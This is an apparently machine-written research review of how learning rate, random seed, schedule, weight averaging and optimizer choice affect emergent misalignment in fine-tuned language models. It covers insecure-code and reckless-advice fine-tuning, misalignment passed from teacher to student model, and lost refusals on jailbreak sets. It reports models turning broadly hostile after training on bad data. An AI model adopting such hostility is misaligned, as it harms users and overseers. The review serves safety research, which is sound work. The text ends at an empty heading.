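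The medical advice results fit better with the idea that behaviors closer to the training data change first. General alignment declined within a few steps, while truthfulness declined in only seven of the 12 models. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint, which came after 88% of the loss progress on average and after more than 90% in four of them. The alignment benchmark covers safety and harm, which are closer to reckless medical advice than the popular misconceptions in the truthfulness benchmark. Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models behave worse on prompts closer to the training data is also consistent with that idea.

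### The same settings can give either pattern

Both models that lost truthfulness early with one random seed kept it longer with another. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 was last safe at step 3, with 5.9% of the task learned. With seed 100 and the same data and learning rate, it was still safe at step 20, after it had learned the whole task. Llama-3.1-70B was last safe at step 12 with seed 100, with none of the task learned, and at step 32 with seed 200, with 93% learned. A random seed typically decides the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices, and apparently that was enough to determine whether a run lost truthfulness early.

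The contrast may be less extreme than it appears from these figures. They give task progress at the last safe checkpoint, and truthfulness could have fallen at any point in the several steps before the next one. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly the whole task within eight steps, so Llama-3.1-70B could have learned a good deal between step 12 and the next checkpoint. The evidence that learning the task and losing truthfulness went together is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, where code security and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.89 over the run.

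This result does not fit well with the strict threshold reading, in which breadth depends only on the loss. Under that reading, two seeds should become untruthful at about the same loss. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had become less truthful just after step 3 on one seed and had not at step 20 on the other, though its loss was almost certainly higher in the first case. Unless the significance test was misleading in one of the runs, breadth depended on something besides the loss.

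However, this result does not clearly support the solution reading. The two runs used identical settings, so neither the learning rate nor the optimizer caused the difference between them. Truthfulness was also significantly reduced by the end of all four runs. The seed affected the timing of the damage, but there is no sign that it affected whether the damage occurred.

Much smaller networks show a comparable spread in timing. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only later begins to get new ones right. Ten copies of a model with about 12,000 parameters were trained to add numbers modulo 10. All ten eventually generalized, the fastest seed at about epoch 320 and the slowest at about 760. Changing the device, or the order in which it summed numbers internally, could also decide whether a particular seed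 generalized, without detectably changing how often seeds generalized on average. This is only an analogy, because the task is tiny and generalizing is the desired outcome, but it shows that timing can differ twofold between runs with the same settings.

A researcher who ran only one seed at each of two learning rates could easily have attributed a difference like this to the learning rate. The choice of measure can also mislead. In the seed-200 run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness fell almost immediately but the alignment gap became significant only after step 36, so which pattern the run fits depends on the test used.

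Schreiber and Goldstein also ask whether vulnerability is a stable trait of a model. They found that 10 of the 12 models had the same TruthfulQA result (affected or unaffected) for code as for medical advice, but with so few models this agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the code runs, nine models lost truthfulness on at least one of the two seeds but only four on both, which suggests that chance plays a considerable part.

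### Model size, or time left after learning the task

Model size was the main predictor of misalignment in the study. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between parameter count and the alignment gap was 0.67, and for medical advice it was 0.90. With insecure code, only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect on both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that there may be a capacity threshold below which misalignment doesn't reliably appear.

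Model size could predict the effect even if it makes no difference to what models eventually learn, because large models may learn the task in fewer steps and so have more time to become misaligned within a single epoch. The timing of the seven runs is consistent with this. In the two models with a consistent effect, the last safe steps were 8, 8, 12 and 24. In the three models with an effect on only one seed, they were 28, 32 and 36, so these models had only just become misaligned when training ended at step 43. With another epoch, their second seeds might well have become misaligned too, and so might some of the models that showed no effect.

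Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each model, so each training step may have moved large models more or less than small ones, relative to what each needed. The correlation with model size may therefore partly reflect differences in learning rate. It also depends heavily on a few points. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be driving it, and GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Training a small and a large model at several learning rates each, until both reached the same loss, would help separate the effects of size and learning rate.

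A threshold at 200 billion parameters could apply only to insecure code, because all 12 models became misaligned after training on medical advice, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Nghiem and colleagues trained their four small models on reckless advice about extreme sports and, as a control, on sensible answers to the same questions. The models gave misaligned answers 7% to 26% of the time after training on the reckless advice, and less than 0.5% of the time after training on the sensible answers. One of the four, Mistral 7B, also passed the 6% line after training on insecure code. That isn't a clear counterexample to the threshold, because the same model also passed the line at nine checkpoints while training on harmless math problems.

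## Does a lower learning rate keep fine-tuning narrow?

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service cannot stop a run early, but they can lower the learning rate, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested this as a substitute for early stopping. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default rate. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56 on the ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

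The size of the reduction is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the ordinary GPT-4o run has a gap of 13.4 percentage points on the alignment benchmark, which would be 1.34 points on the ten-point scale. Measured from that gap, the reduction would be 58%. The two starting gaps may differ because they come from different runs or scoring rules. The drop of 1.82 points is probably not due to chance, but two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs that differed only in seed were 1.36 points apart.

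### A slower walk along the same path

Schreiber and Goldstein chose the low rate to slow training, so that the run would end before the late phase in which their open models became misaligned. The result fits this threshold reading well. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task before any gap appeared. If GPT-4o follows a similar path, a slow run could teach it nearly all of the task while misalignment was only beginning.

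GPT-4o's result at 3% of the default learning rate fits less neatly. In the small models that Luo and colleagues studied, the change in behavior depended on the number of steps times the learning rate. By that rule, a full run at 3% of the default rate changes behavior about as much as the first 3% of steps at the default rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 19% of its steps to learn 93% of the task. GPT-4o would have had to learn much faster, which is possible if OpenAI's default rate is far higher than this task needs.

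Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate and had no checkpoints from either run. They tried to make checkpoints by fine-tuning on one portion of the data after another (100 examples at a time, for instance), but small portions had no measurable effect and large ones skipped over the transition. They estimate that a search over several rates would remove 85% to 95% of the misalignment, but they extrapolate this from early stopping in open models. A longer run at the low rate would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether the low rate had only delayed the gap.

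### Gentler training on harmless data

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested training settings more broadly in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, using harmless training data. They suspected that poor settings were largely to blame for an earlier finding that even ordinary instruction data can make a chat model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

They fine-tuned two Llama chat models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, and varied one setting at a time:

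| Setting | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1×10⁻⁵, 2×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁸, 2×10⁻⁷, 5×10⁻⁷, 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch. To measure safety, Kim and colleagues gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of the requests with the usual settings and 4.62% with the best settings. The best settings also raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

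The 4.62% is probably slightly optimistic because it is the best result of a search. The improvement was also smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, where the unsafe share fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tuned model also did worse on tricky but harmless prompts, scoring 74.8 instead of 80.5, which suggests that some of the improvement came from refusing more in general.

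Most of the changes that helped also reduce how far the weights move in total. One epoch of Dolly takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16, but only 57 with a batch size of 256. Kim and colleagues gave the slower runs extra epochs to compensate, but even five epochs at 256 is only 285 steps. They explain their results by a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Small batches and a high learning rate can easily move the model out of this region.

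Several of their other experiments support this. The farther the fine-tuned weights were from the original ones, the more unsafe answers the model tended to give. Adding random noise to the weights removed the model's refusals before it made the model much less useful. Mixing some of the original weights back in after training made the model safer again.

However, a low rate did more than delay the damage. At 5×10⁻⁵, the unsafe share stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. At 2×10⁻⁵, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% over additional epochs, with about the same MT-Bench score. If the lower rate had only delayed the damage, further training should have made the model less safe.

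The data also matters when the training settings stay the same. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the model gave no unsafe answers. A lower learning rate can therefore help only where the data does damage.

### The running average of weights

Because searching for good settings is expensive, Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training and using the average as the finished model. After each step,

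$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current weights, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old average to keep. The average starts at the original model. The method needs no extra safety data, and in their tests it did better than the search:

| Model | Unsafe answers: usual settings | Best settings | Running average |
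|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

The averaged Llama and Qwen models also kept almost all of their score on harmless prompts. At a larger $\beta$ of 0.4, Llama gave no unsafe answers, but its MT-Bench score fell from 4.46 to 3.29.

Kim and colleagues argue that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model, but how it would do so isn't clear from their formula. The paper gives $\beta$ as 0.1 in the text and 0.25 in the table with the best result. At 0.25, the latest weights make up 75% of the average and the ones before them 19%. After ten steps, the original weights make up less than a millionth. The averaged model should then have nearly the same weights as the final model and behave nearly the same way.

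Training might instead continue from the average after each step. In that case, the formula reduces to multiplying every update by $1-\beta$, which at $\beta = 0.25$ is the same as lowering the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 1.5×10⁻⁵. Such a small change seems unlikely to cut unsafe answers from 16% to under 3%. Even $\beta = 0.01$, which should change almost nothing, reduced them to 10.2%. The improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear, so it is weak evidence that staying close to the original weights protects a model.

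### Lost refusals are not emergent misalignment

Kim and colleagues measured whether a model still refuses harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions. A model can have either problem without the other. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests lacked the broad hostility of the insecure-code models. After ordinary training on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 99.0% for both the original model and the secure-code control.

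The two problems probably also have different causes. Random noise in the weights is enough to destroy refusals, so a model can lose them without learning anything from the data. There is no reason to expect such noise to make a model say it wants to rule the world. The hostility of the insecure-code models, by contrast, depended on the content of the training examples.

Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA cut Llama-2-7B's unsafe answers to 3.7%, about as much as the search over settings did. Yet most known cases of emergent misalignment in open models come from LoRA training, so a method that protects refusals well may not stop bad training data from having broad effects. Kim and colleagues' results make it plausible that learning rate matters for side effects in general, but they provide little evidence about emergent misalignment in particular.

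### Similar misalignment over a thirtyfold range

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* seems to suggest otherwise. It reports that its results were "largely robust" for learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁴, a 30-fold range. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o test lowered the rate by a similar factor of 33.

However, the result comes from a different kind of experiment. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on one kind of bad example, such as reckless medical advice. This misaligned model, the teacher, then answered 240 varied prompts five times each, and a judge model removed every answer that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. The researchers trained a student, initially a copy of the original aligned model, on the remaining answers. Although these answers looked harmless, the student also became misaligned, an effect known as subliminal learning.

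"Robust" refers to this second stage, in which misalignment passes from teacher to student. The researchers tried six learning rates from 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for the student and reported the best run for each training method, but they didn't give the misalignment rate at each learning rate. When they trained models directly on the bad examples, they used a single learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for one epoch. The study therefore doesn't show that the learning rate is unimportant when a model trains directly on bad data.

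Longer training made little difference either. Under supervised fine-tuning, the Llama student's average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Qwen3-14B's rate rose from about 25% to 30% in the second epoch and by less than one point in the third. In a variant where the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them, Llama's rate rose from 34.8% to 40.8% and then 42.2%.

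This early leveling off may explain why the learning rate mattered little. With at most 1,200 answers in batches of eight, most of the change in Llama happened within one epoch, or at most 150 steps. By the steps-times-rate rule, three epochs at 10⁻⁵ correspond to 45 steps at 10⁻⁴. If the student levels off within about 45 steps at 10⁻⁴, every run in the stable range was long enough to reach the same plateau. The threshold reading predicts this, because a lower rate should make no difference once the run is long enough. GPT-4o at 3% of its usual rate may not have reached its plateau.

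The teacher-student setup also has no narrow task that the student could learn separately from the misalignment. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers on many subjects, and it becomes misaligned by doing so. A low learning rate doesn't help here, but it might still help a model learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile.

### Is a gentle run narrow, or only undertrained?

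A learning rate close to zero keeps any model narrow, because it leaves the model almost unchanged. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) studied forgetting across a range of learning rates. The lowest rates produced almost no adaptation, middle rates produced useful learning, and the highest damaged performance on both the new task and older ones. It found no rate that was safe in every case. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) likewise reports that too high a rate in full fine-tuning tends to cause forgetting, while too low a rate with LoRA often makes convergence slow. To show that a lower rate is safer, a study therefore needs to show that the model learned as much as it did at the higher rate.

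*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for safety research in general. People who fine-tune a model usually choose the settings that give the best results on held-out examples of their task. Safety researchers often choose settings arbitrarily, so they may compare models that nobody would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose fine-tuning on tasks with checkable answers and comparing the safety of models that have learned the task.

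Their own experiments show how much this can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, with and without SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the fine-tuned weights to protect refusals:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

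The safest version gained only about a sixth as much accuracy as ordinary LoRA, so its low rate of harmful answers is unimpressive. The most accurate SafeLoRA version kept 97% of ordinary LoRA's gain and still gave fewer than half as many harmful answers, though a comparison on safety alone would rank it below the undertrained version.

GPT-4o's gentle run resembles the better of these two versions. It reached 97.7% of task performance, so it had clearly learned to write insecure code. Kim and colleagues' results are harder to judge. MT-Bench tests an ability that a chat model has before fine-tuning, so a model that had learned almost nothing from Dolly could still score well. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ten examples meant to make it obey every instruction. The best settings reduced unsafe answers from 45.8% to zero, but this may just mean that the model hadn't learned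 to obey.

Undertraining isn't always safer, either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the number of epochs, the LoRA rank and the layers that LoRA changes, but not the learning rate. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy kept rising. Stopping such a run early to protect the model's refusals could therefore leave it at the point where harmful answers are most common. With insecure code, the early checkpoints were safer, which is another reason to treat the two problems separately.

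Comparing models with matched capability rules out the possibility that one of them has barely learned the task. Distinguishing the threshold reading from the solution reading also requires comparing models at equal training loss, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test of schedules. Schreiber and Goldstein could not do this for GPT-4o because they had no access to the loss during training.

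## Do learning rate and schedule matter once models fit the data equally well?

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether misalignment follows training loss across several models and datasets. They then tried to break that link by training one model on one dataset with 29 different learning-rate schedules.

### Misalignment and training loss

All of their runs used LoRA. The models were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Microsoft's Phi-4. The data included insecure code and bad advice on finance, medicine and car maintenance. The judge model gave each answer the usual alignment score and a harmlessness score from 0 to 100. The alignment score partly depends on how coherent the answer is, but for harmlessness the judge had instructions not to count gibberish as harmful.

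In most combinations of model and dataset, the score $S$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the training loss $L$:

$$S \approx a + b \ln L$$

with $b$ positive. If $b$ were 10, for example, each halving of the loss would lower the score by about 7 points.

Phi-4 trained on risky financial advice was an exception, because its loss dropped quickly and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues also note in their slides that the scores fluctuated more at low loss. The fluctuation could be noise from a small set of questions, or it could mean that loss determines breadth less tightly once the fit is good, as the solution reading would allow.

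Two other datasets contained human answers to chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Training on either made the model broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Some of the decline in alignment that accompanies falling loss may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from harmful content.

### The 29 schedules

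For the second step, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps per run. Every schedule began with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. After that, cosine decay lowers the rate along a smooth curve. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a minimum rate of zero is

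$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right)$$

where $T_w$ is the number of warm-up steps and $T$ the length of the run. The rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The cyclic schedules come from Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, who argued that raising the rate now and then can do harm in the short term but help in the long term.

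| Schedule | Learning rate after warm-up | Warm-up steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Falls smoothly from the peak | 5, 30 or 80 |
| Cosine with restarts | Falls in the same way, jumps back up and falls again | 5, 30 or 80 |
| Triangular | Rises and falls in straight lines between two fixed bounds | 5 |
| Triangular2 | As triangular, but the distance between the bounds halves after each cycle | 5 |
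| Exp range | As triangular, but the bounds shrink by a constant factor at every step | 5 |

These schedules may have moved the model by similar amounts, even though they look quite different when plotted. A linear warm-up from zero and a cosine decay to zero both average half the peak learning rate, so the rates in a 300-step cosine run add up to 150 times the peak, whether the warm-up takes 5 steps or 80. The sum of the squared rates, which tracked random drift in Luo and colleagues' small models, differs by only about 3% between those two warm-ups. A triangular schedule that starts from zero also averages half its peak.

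The training curves look consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report that cyclic runs with the same learning rate had very similar losses throughout, and that the cosine runs differed early on but ended with similar losses.

### The Max Score Difference

Zhang and colleagues compared the runs by their Max Score Difference, the largest gap in score among pairs where the run with the lower loss is also the better aligned:

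$$D = \max\,\{\,S_A - S_B \;:\; L_A < L_B\,\}$$

For example, three hypothetical runs might have losses of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.04 and scores of 40, 34 and 37. The third run has a lower loss than the second but scores 3 points higher, so this pair counts toward $D$. The other two pairs don't count because the run with the lower loss has the worse score, consistent with the general trend. $D$ is therefore 3.

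Zhang and colleagues computed $D$ on three sets of questions. One was the set from the original emergent-misalignment experiment, another a benchmark of 320 harmfulness questions, and the third a sample of 200 ordinary user questions that they had generated with other language models. They also repeated the calculation on smaller subsets:

| Question set | Questions | $D$, harmlessness | $D$, alignment | Correlation of loss and alignment score |
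|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 15.7 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness | 50 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| Harmfulness | 100 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary user | 24 | 18.8 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary user | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Original | 24 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 0.83 |

With 24 harmfulness questions, one schedule seemed to produce a model almost 16 points less harmful than another model that fit the data less well. With all 320 questions, the largest gap was about 2 points. If one schedule had produced a model that was, say, 10 points less harmful on average, the gap would have settled near 10 as the number of questions grew.

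### How a small question set creates a second solution

The 16-point gap reflects a real difference in how the two runs behaved on those 24 harmfulness questions, since it is too large to come from the randomness of individual answers. The models answered each question 100 times, giving 2,400 answers per run. Scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so resampling the answers would typically move a run's average by one point at most.

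Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from which questions a test happens to include. When two models answer the same $N$ questions $K$ times each, the standard error of the difference in their average scores is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and $\sigma_a$ is the noise from sampling answers. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the $\sigma_a$ term. Wang found that $\sigma_a$ is usually larger than $\sigma_q$ in ordinary benchmarks, so repeated sampling helps a lot there. With 100 answers per question, almost all of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

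Suppose 29 runs are equally aligned on average, but the difference between any two of them varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run might be worse on questions about money and another on questions about family. The standard error of a comparison between two runs is then about 4 points with 24 questions and about 1 with 320. But $D$ comes from the most extreme of up to 406 pairs, so it would typically be around 11 points with 24 questions and 3 with 320, even though the runs are equally aligned.

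Zhang and colleagues' gaps shrank somewhat faster than this, probably because loss has a real effect on alignment, so fewer pairs go against the trend as the noise falls.

The original questions can't settle the matter, because there are only 24 of them and the gap stays at 16 to 17 points. The 24 are also just eight questions in three formats each (plain text, JSON and a template). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that such variants aren't independent evidence. In that study, the correlation among paraphrases of a question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A researcher who compared two learning rates on the original questions alone could easily mistake a gap of 10 points for a narrower solution.

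### What the null result leaves open

The result favors the threshold reading for these settings. Loss predicted the alignment score well on the full harmfulness set, and no schedule scored more than about 2 points above the trend. But the experiment used only LoRA on one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated seeds. They also concede that the experiment can't rule out that the runs reached different minima that are equally misaligned.

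The bigger limitation is probably that the settings varied so little. The published training curves are for learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$. If all the runs used one of these two rates, they may form two clusters, with the higher rate giving both lower loss and more misalignment. Both readings would then predict a strong correlation, because the runs at the higher rate got further in training. The comparisons at nearly equal loss would mostly be between schedules with the same peak rate.

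Schedules may also matter more at higher learning rates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tried LoRA learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$ on nine models and found that about $10^{-3}$ was best at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also compared cosine decay with a constant rate on one 8-billion-parameter model. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the two schedules gave almost the same validation loss (loss on examples held back from training). At $10^{-3}$, cosine was clearly better, and at $3 \times 10^{-3}$, the constant-rate runs became unstable.

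These rates aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues', because the LoRA scaling may differ. Multiplying the learning rate by the scaling factor gives a rough common measure. On this measure, O'Neill and colleagues' best setting is $5 \times 10^{-4}$. With the common choice of rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ becomes $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ under square-root scaling or $0.6 \times 10^{-4}$ under ordinary scaling. Under either scaling, Zhang and colleagues' published curves come from rates below O'Neill and colleagues' best, in the range where schedules made little difference to the fit.

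Low scores may also have hidden differences between models. On the harmfulness questions, the average was 22 for harmlessness and 18 for alignment, so the models were behaving badly on most of them. Two models that differ noticeably on milder questions might both score close to the bottom here. This could make all the gaps smaller than they would be on a better-balanced test, but it can't explain why the gap shrank, since the average was about the same on the 24-question subset.

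Kaplan's experiment, at the other end of the scale, shows that even a precise null result can depend on how researchers test the models. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on two versions of a medical advice dataset, one with 75% harmful advice and one with none. When the models could reason before answering questions about self-interest, both chose the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the difference was within 3 points. With reasoning switched off, they differed by 30 points. Kaplan attributes only part of the larger gap to the lack of room at the top of the scale when reasoning was on.

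The ordinary user questions are a better test in this respect, because the average harmlessness score was 68, but the result on them is weaker. The largest gap was 4 points, and a correlation of 0.51 means loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in alignment scores. Some of the rest is surely noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### Other side effects at equal task performance

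In studies of forgetting, a schedule has made a large difference. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove for plain SGD that the damage a single step can do to old abilities has an upper bound, whose main term is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$. They therefore set the learning rate at each step to

$$\eta_k = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_k}}$$

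where $\kappa$ is a constant and $L_k$ is a running average of recent losses. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold, up to a fixed cap. This is roughly the opposite of cosine decay, which takes its largest steps early.

They tested the method by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors:

| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four general tests | Change on TruthfulQA |
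|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 |
| Loss-adaptive schedule | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 |

An ordinary schedule with a small learning rate also reduced the loss of general ability to 1.5 points, but the model scored only 65.8% on the new facts. Across two models and three tasks, the loss-adaptive schedule reduced forgetting by 93%.

This is uncertain support for the solution reading. The models had equal accuracy but not equal training loss, so the ordinary run may just have trained further. The training data was also harmless, and the damage was to knowledge and truthfulness.

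Zhang and colleagues' warm-ups provide a rough test of whether large early steps also cause emergent misalignment. An 80-step warm-up keeps the learning rate low while the loss is still high, much as Prashant and colleagues recommend. If large early steps cause the misalignment, those runs should have stayed better aligned than runs with a 5-step warm-up at the same final loss. The small gaps on the harmfulness questions give no sign of this, though 80 steps may be too few for a fair test.

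O'Neill and colleagues also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal validation loss by how flat the minimum was, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The flatter run did better on the training task in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and on whether they used LoRA. The effect is weak, but it suggests that loss doesn't capture everything about a fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues say they want to measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, next.

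### A sweep that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary the learning rate far more than the schedule. With O'Neill and colleagues' LoRA settings, a reasonable range would be $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. A rate of $3 \times 10^{-3}$ would be risky, because Llama-3.1-8B did no better than its untuned version in 16 runs at that rate.

Every run would have to reach the same low training loss, which takes a lot of compute. If progress depends on steps times learning rate, a run at a thirtieth of the highest rate needs about 30 times as many steps. If the fastest run takes 300 steps, the slowest would take 9,000. At 16 examples per step, that is 24 passes through a dataset of 6,000 examples, and the repetition might itself change what the model learns. Avoiding repetition would require about 144,000 different examples, or 48,000 if the learning rates covered only a tenfold range.

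Checkpoints rarely have exactly the same loss, so *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) chooses a target loss and takes a weighted average of the results from the checkpoints just before and after it. Repeating this at several target losses would show whether any gap in results between learning rates closes as the fit improves.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. The gap of 1.36 points between Schreiber and Goldstein's two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1. Detecting a one-point difference between two learning rates would then take about 15 seeds at each, by Kaplan's rule that a test reliably detects differences of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate from two runs is very rough, and the smaller models in Kaplan's study varied much less between seeds, so a pilot experiment should come first.

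Using more questions is the easiest part. Zhang and colleagues have 1,414 ordinary user questions but used only 200 to compare schedules. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many questions, so using the full set should cut the noise by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers should also decide in advance the largest difference they will treat as none, for example 2 points, and conclude that two learning rates are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Each learning rate would also need its own control runs on good advice.

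## Does the choice of optimizer change how broadly a model generalizes?

Zhang and colleagues compared 29 schedules, which changed the size of the updates over a run but not the rule that computes them. A different optimizer also changes the direction of each update, so it is more likely to reach a different solution at the same training loss.

### Three update rules

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Let $W_t$ be one such matrix at step $t$, $G_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. Plain SGD subtracts $\eta_t G_t$ from $W_t$ at each step.

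AdamW keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,G_t, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2$$

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,W_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}$$

The squares, roots and division apply to each weight separately. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often about 0.9 and 0.95, set how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. AdamW corrects this by dividing the first average by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^t$, which makes a large difference early on and almost none later. The hats mark the corrected averages. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

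$M_t$ is the momentum. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it averages roughly the last ten gradients, which preserves the direction they share and partly cancels the noise from single batches. SGD often uses momentum too.

Weight decay, set by $\lambda$, shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta_t\lambda$ per step. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a thousand steps shrink the weights by about 1%. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the model toward zero rather than toward the original model. In LoRA, only the added matrices shrink, so weight decay pulls the model toward the original.

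Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It computes the momentum and splits it by a singular value decomposition:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t = P_t\Sigma_t Q_t^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t P_t Q_t^\top$$

Here $\beta$ has the same role as $\beta_1$. The columns of $P_t$ and $Q_t$ describe separate directions of change, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$ holds their strengths, the singular values. Muon discards the strengths, so every direction gets a step of the same size. In practice, Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, an approximation that takes less compute but makes the steps only roughly equal. Users can add weight decay as in AdamW, and they typically train embeddings and biases with Adam.

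Take a gradient with singular values 10 and 1:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5\\ 4.5 & 5.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The strong direction changes all four weights alike. The weak one raises the two on the diagonal and lowers the other two. On the first step, without weight decay, the optimizers subtract these matrices times the learning rate:

| Optimizer | First row | Second row | Strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|
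| Gradient descent | 5.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 5.5 | 10 : 1 |
| AdamW | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 : 0 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 : 1 |

AdamW misses the weak direction entirely here, because all four gradients are positive and its first step uses only their signs. If $G$ had 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, AdamW would move both directions equally, as Muon does. Its behavior depends on how the directions line up with individual weights, and Muon's does not. (In the earlier two-weight example the gradient had a single row and therefore a single direction, which is why Muon ended where gradient descent did.)

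These ratios don't indicate how broadly a model will generalize. Muon would begin with a narrower mix than gradient descent if a hostile character were the strong direction and the particular security holes the weak one, and with a broader mix if the reverse were true.

### Fine-tuning with the optimizer of pretraining

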